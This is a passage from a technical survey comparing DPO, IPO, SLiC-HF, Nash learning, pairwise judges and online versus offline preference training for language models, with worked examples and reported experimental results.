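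### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The most controlled test trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled 150,000 preference pairs. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference policy. It also beat PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. That version of PPO used no learned reward model, so errors in one can't explain the result. The result shows that PPO, at least as the team ran it, was a poor optimiser.

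For summaries of Reddit posts, the team used the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected and had GPT-4 compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. At higher temperatures PPO got much worse, while DPO declined less. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On these pairs GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, roughly two times in three.

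The same two policies then summarised news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. PPO did worse even though it had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, and being able to use such prompts is supposed to be one of the benefits of a reward model.

The third task was single-turn dialogue, using Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations with preference labels. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred responses. It roughly matched best-of-128 sampling, which requires far more compute.

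These results established DPO's reputation, but the comparison with PPO was weak. For dialogue, the team used a publicly available PPO model instead of training one. They couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter base model, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO. On summaries, best-of-n sampling with the learned reward model also did worse than DPO. Best-of-n doesn't use PPO, so bad PPO settings can't explain this result. The reward model may have been poor, although best-of-n is also limited to what the supervised model can write. In addition, a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy from 2020 had beaten human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the 6-billion-parameter PPO policy in the DPO comparison. These figures aren't strictly comparable because people judged the 2020 summaries and GPT-4 judged the later ones.

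DPO had barely any tuning in the 2023 experiments either. Swamy and colleagues later spent a lot of time tuning it for the same summarisation task and reported much higher scores than earlier papers. The 2023 results show that DPO is easy to get working, but they are poor evidence that a good reward model adds nothing.

### Other methods without a reward model

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which came out shortly before DPO, raises the log-probability of the chosen response until it exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin. A second term keeps the policy close to the supervised model by training it to reproduce good example responses, so the method doesn't need a frozen copy of the reference policy.

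*SLiC-HF: Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback* tested training with and without a separate model to judge the summaries. The direct version trained on the existing Reddit comparisons. In the other versions, the policy generated eight new summaries per post, and either a reward model or a pairwise ranking model picked winners and losers. A pairwise ranking model reads two responses together and picks the better one without scoring either.

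| Training | Wins against human-written summaries |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 45% |
| Direct, no judge | 83% |
| New summaries, reward model | 82–84% |
| New summaries, ranking model | 86% |

On these figures the reward model added nothing and the ranking model added about 3 points. But the ranking model was also the evaluator, which may favour the policy trained on its choices. The direct version was less stable. Its summaries kept getting longer as training went on, and the team used the ranking model to choose which checkpoint to keep. They didn't test the direct version with human evaluators. People preferred the summaries of a 770-million-parameter policy to OpenAI's PPO summaries by 66% to 34%, but that policy had learned from an 11-billion-parameter ranking model.

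Identity preference optimisation (IPO) responds to a flaw in DPO. Most pairs have a single label, so within the data the chosen response wins 100% of the time, even if only 80% of people would choose it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a certain win means an infinite gap in reward. The exact minimiser of DPO's loss then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, and no value of β can prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore replace the loss with

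IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

where h = log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)). Training now aims for a fixed gap and corrects the policy if it overshoots. With β at 1, the target makes the chosen response about 1.6 times as probable, relative to the rejected one, as it was under the reference policy.

This loss is derived from a different goal, which is to maximise the chance of beating a response drawn from the distribution that supplied the pairs, minus the usual KL penalty. That chance is always between 0 and 1, so it can't overwhelm the penalty. In the three-response example, if the reference policy supplies the pairs, the best policy under IPO has probabilities of 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. These are much closer to the reference policy's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 than RLHF's 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04 are. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems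 with a handful of possible responses.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* includes a table that presents DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF as one loss with different settings. They differ mainly in when the loss stops pushing the policy to favour the preferred response in a pair more strongly over the rejected one.

| Method | Loss | When the pressure ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Never, though it fades as h grows |
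| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | At h = 1/(2β), then it reverses |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − log π(w) + log π(l)), plus a term for example responses | When w leads l by the margin δ |

Contrastive preference learning, published in 2024, applies the idea to control tasks such as moving a robot arm. It assumes that people judge a clip by how much its actions lose compared with the best possible ones, not by the total reward collected. Under that assumption, the policy's log-probabilities for the actions can replace rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The method resembles the one Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published in 2012.

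Another approach from 2024, zeroth-order policy gradient, keeps reinforcement learning but gets its signal directly from people. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's weights, and people compare the results from before and after the change. The algorithm uses how often people prefer the changed policy to estimate how much better or worse it is, then adjusts the weights accordingly. This removes the reward model, but every update needs new human judgements, which is the problem the reward model solved.

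Some methods presented as simpler than RLHF remove the reinforcement learning but keep the reward model. RRHF, for example, trains the policy to rank several responses correctly, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ranking comes from a reward model.

### Does the direct loss regularise badly?

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO and related methods make poor use of the reference policy. If that policy is already ideal on some prompts and performs badly on others, training should improve it on the latter and leave it unchanged on the rest. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can do this. Any improvement where the policy performs badly comes with some harm where it was ideal.

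A case with two responses shows why. People prefer A to B 73% of the time, and the reference policy already gives A 73% of the time, which Hu and colleagues would count as ideal. DPO measures change relative to the reference policy, so this existing match does not count towards the preference it is fitting. With β at 1, it raises the share of A to 88%.

Hu and colleagues also object to how DPO and IPO behave as β changes. When β is large, the trained policy stays near the reference policy, as it should. When β is small, they want the policy to give each response in proportion to how often people prefer it, but DPO and IPO converge on always giving the most popular one. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, both methods put nearly all the probability on the first. And where each prompt has one pair with one label, the exact solution to DPO does not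 depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

Their alternative, EXPO, comes in two versions. One fits the policy's own probabilities to the preferences, without dividing by the reference policy's, and adds a separate penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. This version recovered the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On Anthropic's dialogue data, both versions had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, as judged by GPT-4.

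The best reply is that these are mostly faults of the RLHF objective, which DPO inherits. Under that objective, the best policy for a given reward is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β), whichever method finds it. PPO with a perfect reward model would also turn 73% into 88% and converge on a single response as β shrinks. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone asking for a summary probably wants the one that most people would prefer, rather than a worse one 27% of the time. EXPO has no reward model either, so if Hu and colleagues are right, their work supports changing the direct loss rather than going back to two stages.

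The problem with single labels is harder to dismiss. In theory it affects a separate reward model just as much, since the best-fitting scores would also be infinitely far apart. In practice, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue, developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty keeps working. DPO lacks this protection. Early stopping and similar measures do keep DPO near the reference policy, but they do so by preventing it from reaching the solution at which it is proven to match RLHF. Hu and colleagues note that these measures weaken DPO's link to RLHF, because the derivation assumes unconstrained optimisation.

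### Which assumptions need testing

The case for redundancy is sound as mathematics. Whether it holds for real language models depends on these assumptions:

1. The preference pairs cover the responses that the trained policy will produce. The equivalence theorems don't need this, but they assume perfect optimisation, and a partly trained policy may behave differently on responses that appear in no pair.
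2. Scores are no easier to learn from a limited number of labels than a policy is. Matching classes guarantee that both networks can represent the same solutions, not that both find them equally quickly.
3. The policy network can represent the best policy. If it can't, each route has to settle for an approximation, and the two may settle for different ones.
4. Both routes start with the same information. A larger reward model, or one trained on other people's labels, breaks this assumption.
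5. Imperfect training does similar damage on both routes. PPO can exploit errors in a reward model, while DPO can overfit to single labels.
6. People's preferences fit a single set of scores. They may not, even when people rank the responses consistently. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires 88% to prefer A to C, and if the true figure is 75%, no scores fit. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't fix this. It is as much a problem for a standard reward model as for DPO, so it counts against both and in favour of judges that compare responses directly.

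## The case for keeping a judge but not a single learned score

DPO drops the separate reward network but still assumes one score per response. Other researchers keep a judge that can assess any new response but drop the learned score. Some of them object that a single number can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so the judge should compare responses directly. Others see no need to learn the number from preference pairs when a written standard or a computer program can supply it.

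### A cycle that no scores can fit

Suppose three raters rank three responses to the same prompt. The rankings below are the standard example of the Condorcet paradox, as in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020).

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward model can match these majority preferences, because its scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

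The Bradley–Terry formula turns each two-to-one majority into a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the circle would have to add up to 2.08, but for any set of scores they add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that scores that fit exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop.

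A developer can still train a reward model on these votes. If the data contains equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, and RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. If it contains twice as many comparisons of A with B, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.13 for C and 0 for B, although nobody's preferences have changed. With β at 0.05 and a reference policy that treats the three equally, the best policy then gives A 93% of the time, even though two of the three raters prefer C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, that whenever the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit exactly, the best scores depend on how often each response appears in the data.

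A reward model can also pick the wrong winner when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Xing, about 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but the fitted scores rank B first because of its large margin over C. Xing suggests that this can happen when some differences are easier to notice than others, so that the votes reflect how noticeable a difference is as well as how large it is.

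### Judging responses in pairs

A pairwise preference model compares two responses together, as SLiC-HF's ranking model did, and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. It trains on the same preference pairs as a reward model, but it doesn't have to compute that probability from two separate scores, so it can learn all three of the two-to-one majorities. As *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model if a developer restricts it to the difference between two scores.

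Reading responses in pairs takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. Comparing eight responses with one another takes 28 readings, while a reward model needs eight. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents the general preference model, which reads each response only once and turns it into a short list of numbers. In the smallest version, the list has two numbers. If one response gets (a, b) and another gets (c, d), the log-odds of preferring the first are proportional to ad − bc. Swapping the responses flips the sign, as it should. If the second number is always 1, the formula reduces to a − c, a difference in scores.

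Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. Response A beats response B if B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three responses whose arrows are a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that no arrow on the page can beat all three arrows in the cycle at once, even though a fourth response might be better than all three responses. Longer lists can represent this case, but for any fixed length, some cycles are still too complicated. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the arrow comparison, so that a clearly better response can win on its score.

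### A policy that no other policy beats

When preferences form a cycle there is no best response, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that does at least as well as any rival in a head-to-head comparison. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that people prefer a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from a rival policy π′. The aim is

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

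This describes a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. The table shows how often people prefer each of four policies when the rival always gives the same response.

| Policy | Rival gives A | Rival gives B | Rival gives C | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
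| Always C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Each a third of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The equal mixture is the Nash solution because no rival beats it more than half the time. The solution also changes smoothly with the population. Suppose that 34% of people share rater 1's ranking and 33% share each of the others. The Nash solution is then 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. A policy that maximises reward with no KL penalty instead always gives A, though 66% of people prefer C. If the extra percentage point moves to rater 2's group, that policy switches entirely to B.

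The equal mixture doesn't make the three raters happier on average, though. Whether the policy always gives A or mixes all three, the raters get their second choice on average. The mixture is fairer, because it spreads the disappointment evenly, and it adds variety. Those advantages matter for a question of taste or opinion, but less for a question with a right answer.

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to both sides of the game, which guarantees a single solution. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, samples one response from the current policy and another from a blend of the current and reference policies. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response is better. A reinforcement learning update then uses that probability, minus a half and minus the KL penalty, in place of the reward.

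In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) train a single policy against itself. Their method, self-play preference optimisation, samples several attempts from the policy and rewards each one by the share of the others it beats. Suppose the policy currently gives A half the time, and B and C a quarter each. The win rates are 0.50 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.54 for C, so training moves the policy towards C. As C becomes more common, B wins more often, and the rewards shift again. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies during training approaches an equal mixture of A, B and C.

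Both methods therefore still give reinforcement learning one number per response. That number is a win rate against the policy's current outputs, so it changes during training, unlike a frozen reward model's score.

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on small problems and simulated robots, not on language models. In a test with three options, they simulated groups of raters whose combined preferences formed cycles. Self-play found the right mixture of options almost exactly, while training with a reward model favoured one option. When the simulated rater made random mistakes, self-play matched the reward model on some robot tasks and did noticeably worse on others. This version of self-play used the rater's choices directly, so it lacked the averaging that a reward model provides. A learned pairwise model might recover some of that benefit, but they left the question open.

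Munos and colleagues tried Nash learning on summaries, using Google's PaLM 2 language model as the evaluator. PaLM 2 preferred the best version of Nash-MD to an RLHF baseline 60% of the time, but with other blend settings Nash-MD scored between 28% and 56%. Pure self-play scored 49%. A policy trained only to beat the fixed supervised model, a goal close to IPO's, scored 15%. The researchers say the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

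### Are pairwise judges better in practice?

Huang and colleagues made a closer comparison by training three kinds of judge on the same preference data and testing them on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses. For the two designs that use arrows, the table gives the better of two sizes.

| Judge | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score | 55.9% | 70.1% |
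| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid | 57.6% | 71.0% |

With the larger model, replacing the score gained nothing, and adding to it gained less than a point. Small design choices mattered about as much. Removing a rule that fixes the length of the arrows lowered one Llama hybrid from 71.0% to 70.0% and raised the other from 70.7% to 71.3%. The benchmark is also poorly suited to measuring the benefits of representing cycles, because a sufficiently accurate score would be enough to answer every question correctly.

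The differences were larger when Huang and colleagues used the Gemma judges to train policies. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator, the policy trained with the score won 40.9% of comparisons, the one trained with the general preference model 42.1%, and the one trained with the hybrid 46.8%. But the hybrid run also used a new training schedule, which relied mainly on the score at first and gave the arrows more weight later. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, the schedule alone added 1.75 points.

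### How often preferences form cycles

The benefit of a pairwise judge depends on how common cycles are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They prove that with three or more labellers, under a standard model of random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

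That result is compatible with cycles being rare. If three raters rank at random, any given trio of responses has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. A set of 100 responses contains 161,700 trios, so about 9,000 of them would form cycles, but more than 94% would not. Real raters also agree more than random ones do.

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 32 models and 15,001 votes. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, where a pure cycle like the one above would give 100%. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty, so the effect is probably real but small. Giving each model a single score lost about 0.003 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit.

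Each of these votes compares models on a different prompt. Averaging over prompts and people can create cycles, as Xing notes, but it could also hide cycles among the responses to a single prompt. A reward model has to score those responses, so the Arena figure is only indirect evidence of how much information about preferences its scores lose.

A larger study of 1.8 million Arena votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), found a different fault. Votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores imply. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking, so the scores had the order about right but understated how strongly voters preferred one version to another. In RLHF, the responses being compared often come from one policy and resemble each other, so reward models may have the same fault.

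Elections offer a rough comparison, because ranked ballots show whether one candidate would beat every other head to head. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, report such a winner in 99.6% of 538 American ranked-choice elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 online polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) gives 86% for a broad collection that includes sports results, and 37% for rankings of cities. Ties account for some of the cases without a winner, but the spread still suggests that the frequency of cycles depends heavily on the subject. People may disagree about what makes a poem good in more ways than they disagree about candidates.

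For most training, then, the single score is a reasonable approximation, and it has practical advantages. PPO can use it after sampling one response per prompt, while a win rate requires at least two. Best-of-n sampling needs a top response, and a score identifies one unless there is an exact tie. Pairwise judges also share some of the reward model's problems. If labellers split evenly because they missed a serious error, a pairwise model learns the even split too. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't show whether two responses are equally good or whether people failed to see the difference.

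### Judges that do not depend on preference pairs

A language model that labels preference pairs can also write its reasoning before it gives a grade or picks a winner. Human preferences may enter only through its instructions and earlier training, or a developer may train it further by rewarding verdicts that match people's labels. Either way, it can assess any new response, so it can do the reward model's job. People can also check its written reasoning, though that reasoning may not be what determined the verdict.

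These judges also produce cycles when they compare pairs. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested several judges on 16 summaries of each of 100 documents. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. For one judge, the rate on its worst document was 30%, higher than the 25% that coin flips would give. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

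If these cycles are just errors, a policy should not learn them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges grading one response at a time were far less inconsistent in this way than judges comparing pairs, and it treats consistency as generally a sign of a more capable judge. In that case, the single score may be an advantage because it forces the judge to be consistent.

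Some cycles have a structure, however. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings. A judge might prefer A to B for honesty, B to C for helpfulness and C to A for brevity. The cyclic test data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* arose in this way, from ratings on separate criteria, with the criterion changing from one pair to the next.

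A written rubric prevents such switching by fixing the criteria in advance. For a question about a medicine, it might give five points for the correct maximum dose, three for a warning about alcohol and one for staying under 150 words. A language model checks each item, and the points add up to a reward. An answer with the right dose and length gets 6, and one with the warning and the right length gets 4. The total is still a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. Whoever writes the rubric decides how much a warning is worth, whereas a reward model would infer it from people's choices. Preference pairs can still help set the weights or test whether the totals match people's judgements. A rubric can score any number of new responses, but each new kind of prompt may need a new rubric.

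Verifiable rewards depart furthest from human preferences. A program checks the final answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or runs code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. People supply the problems and the answers or tests, but none of the reward is learned from comparisons. The rest of the RLHF objective can stay the same. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the weight of every correct response by about 7.4, which raises the success rate to 65%.

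| Judge | What people supply | What it can score | Can it represent a cycle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | Preference pairs | Any response | No |
| Pairwise preference model | Preference pairs | Any response, relative to another | Yes |
| Language model that reasons first | Instructions, sometimes preference pairs | Any response | Only when it compares pairs |
| Written rubric | Criteria and weights | Responses to prompts that have a rubric | No |
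| Programmatic check | Correct answers or tests | Responses to problems that have a check | No |

A programmatic check can score a million fresh samples without a trained judge, but only where there is a way to recognise a correct answer. It also gives the same reward to a clear proof and an unreadable one, and to sound reasoning and a lucky guess. A developer who cares about those differences, or who wants the model to write a good condolence letter, still needs some other judge.

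## Whether the gain comes from the reward model or from fresh samples

PPO uses both a separate reward model and fresh samples, and offline DPO uses neither, so the best evidence of which one matters comes from methods that use only one of them.

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No separate judge | Offline DPO | DPO plus a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples |
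| Separate judge | Offline training on pairs that the judge labelled | PPO, online DPO |

Researchers tried all four in 2024, on models that are small by today's standards.

### The same loss, online and offline

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) provides the most controlled comparison. Its main experiments trained every policy with the IPO loss, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The offline runs took their responses from a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt and a judge picked the better one. Neither set of runs used PPO, so the form of the update can't explain any difference.

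To have a known standard of quality, the team trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human labels, treated its choices as the truth, and used it to relabel all the data. The team trained the offline policies directly on these labels. For the online runs, it trained a second preference model on the same labels and used it to evaluate the fresh responses. Both sides therefore started with the same information. The second model had 770 million parameters, the same as the policy, and was a pairwise preference model, not a reward model.

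The comparison used four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena. The team measured how often the golden model preferred a policy's responses to those of a strong fixed policy, and plotted this win rate against the KL divergence from the supervised model. For both online and offline policies, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The online policies generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, because the offline results pool runs with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting.

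### Five explanations for the gap

An online run produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this range caused the gain, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the judge's labels, and trained offline policies on them in random order. These policies did little better than those trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to the online result. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy starts from the same point and goes through the same updates. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm. Apparently, the policy needs to train on a response at roughly the stage when it would produce that response itself.

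The team presents this as a test of coverage, but it also separates the effect of the judge from the effect of fresh samples. A run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each yields 128,000 pairs, and the shuffled set contains every verdict the judge gave on them. On three of the four datasets, a policy trained on those verdicts out of order gained little, so a separate judge helped little without fresh samples.

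The second explanation was that the fixed responses were not good enough. The team took pairs from the final online policy, which wrote much better responses, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the supervised model. In theory, the result should have been better than the policy that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that the data covers every possible response, and a highly trained policy writes only a narrow range of them. In a further test, pairs worked better when at least one response came from the supervised model. Training starts from that model, so such pairs are effectively fresh early in the run.

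*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen response in a preference pair matters most. *WPO* (2024) found that mixing the policy's own responses with other models' worked best, and that it was more important for the rejected response to come from the policy than for the chosen one. These findings would fit together if the best pair sets a strong response against one that the policy would currently write.

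The third explanation was that the judge is a better classifier than the policy. The judges did classify better: they agreed with the golden labels on about 70% to 90% of their training pairs, while offline policies, ranking responses by implicit reward, reached at most about 70%. But among offline policies, classification accuracy was hardly correlated with the quality of the responses they wrote. The online policies wrote the best responses, yet classified slightly less than half of the original pairs correctly.

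Tang and colleagues attribute this odd result to how each kind of training changes the policy. In online training, the policy's responses change as soon as it improves on one batch, so it is never trained to rank a fixed set. Offline training does train it to rank a fixed set, but often makes both responses in a pair less probable, and the lost probability goes to responses that appear in no pair.

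To test the fourth explanation, the team replaced the contrastive loss with one that only raises the probability of the better response. The gap between online and offline remained, except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as a real online run, so coverage may explain most of the gap when the loss doesn't penalise the worse response.

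Finally, they increased the policy to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly, and the results don't show whether it would close. It narrowed faster on two of the three tasks they compared when the offline training used the shuffled online pairs. The team didn't use the leading models of 2024, so the gap may be a different size in those models and in today's. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues also found that training on fresh samples beat offline DPO.

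### The response that nobody compared

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how bad the result can be if offline training moves probability to responses outside the data. The example has three responses and a single preference pair, in which A beats B.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
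| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss for this pair is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero, however the remaining probability is divided between A and C. DPO can therefore give a probability of 0.9 to C, which nobody has compared with anything. PPO can't, because the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by a factor, and C's reference probability is zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

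The example depends on the zero in the first row. A language model gives every response some probability, so suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.0001. The policy in the second row still minimises the DPO loss, but now PPO can reach it too, if the reward model scores C high enough. That policy makes C nine times as probable as A, so C's score must be 10.7 × β higher than A's. At β = 1 the gap is 10.7 points, which means the reward model predicts that people would almost certainly prefer C. At β = 0.05 the gap is only 0.54, which means a predicted 63% preference for C, and a reward model could easily make an error that large on a response it has no labels for.

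So the strict separation between the two methods disappears for real models, as the equivalence theorem of Rafailov and colleagues predicts, but the methods still differ in which policy training selects among those that fit the labels equally well. The policy that gives C nine times in ten has a KL divergence of about 8 from the reference policy, while one that always gives A has a divergence of 0.69. PPO measures this divergence on its own samples, so its penalty rises as soon as C becomes common. The DPO loss is the same for both policies, because C never appears in it.

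Xu and colleagues also ran a small experiment, with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks, in which the reference policy gave the unlabelled responses substantial probability. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23, a much milder failure than 0.9 and probably a more realistic one. The reward model made similar mistakes, giving high scores to responses outside the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from acting on them.

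### What the data has to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this difference. It assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference policy, and that the learned reward, whether explicit or implicit, is accurate on average over that policy's responses. The learned reward can still be very wrong on rare responses. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in 10,000 times and the learned reward for it is 10 points too high. This adds only 0.01 to the average squared error, but it does serious damage if the trained policy writes that response half the time.

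The damage depends on the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Let C be the largest value of this ratio for any response and any policy that training might produce. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy grows at most in proportion to C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error. They use the term "global coverage" for an upper bound on this ratio that holds for all such policies. DPO needs global coverage because its loss doesn't limit how probable an unlabelled response may become.

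RLHF needs less data coverage because its penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. The reference policy is one of the options and has no penalty, so the best policy must do at least as well after its own penalty is subtracted. That penalty, β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference, therefore can't exceed its gain in score. If all scores lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R, so the divergence is at most 2R/β. The data then only has to cover policies within that distance, which Song and colleagues call local coverage. The proof uses fresh responses because measuring the current policy's divergence requires samples from it.

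The theorem assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising them. Without a bound, RLHF fails in the same way as DPO. The result that DPO can do infinitely badly again requires a response with zero reference probability. The divergence that the theorem allows for RLHF can also be large. With scores between −3 and 3 and β at 0.1, the limit is 60, while the DPO policies in the paper's summarisation experiments had divergences of 45 and 69. Song and colleagues also note that some individual responses can become enormously more probable even when the divergence is modest. The proof identifies a real mechanism, but it doesn't show that this mechanism explains the gap between DPO and PPO in practice.

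More recent theory supports the same conclusion. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes instead that people tend to prefer the responses an ideal language model would write more often. It finds a better guarantee for an objective resembling RLHF than for one resembling DPO, although the error of both shrinks in proportion to the number of labels. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) repeats the coverage result but overstates it. It says online methods need data covering only the best policy, whereas Song and colleagues require coverage of every policy within the KL limit and suspect that covering the best one isn't enough. The survey also credits online methods with exploring good responses that the data lacks. They can write such responses, but the reward model has to score them without labels for anything similar.

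Missing labels do less damage when responses resemble each other. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses whose reward depended on 16 shared features, with labels for only 50 of them. DPO made the preferred responses in the data less probable and correctly moved probability to the best response, which had no labels. When the responses had nothing in common, DPO moved probability to unlabelled ones whether they were good or not. Real text lies between these two cases.

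### Fresh samples without a judge

Based on their theory, Song and colleagues propose a simple fix called HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed preference pairs, draws fresh responses from the policy, and uses them only to measure and penalise the KL divergence. Nobody labels or scores these responses, so HyPO is an unusually direct test of what fresh samples can do on their own.

| Summaries | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO divergence | HyPO divergence |
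| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4-billion-parameter policy | 42.2% | 46.4% | 45 | 27 |
| 2.8-billion-parameter policy | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69 | 49 |

GPT-4 was the evaluator, and the figures are averages over three runs. HyPO gained 4 to 6 percentage points and stayed much closer to the reference policy. It also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scoring 30.7% against 28.4% after a correction for length.

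So part of the benefit of fresh samples does not come from scoring them. But HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO achieved on the same summaries in other work. Song and colleagues concede that their theory may not explain all the advantages of RLHF, and suggest that a learned reward may generalise better than a policy.

### When freshness matters

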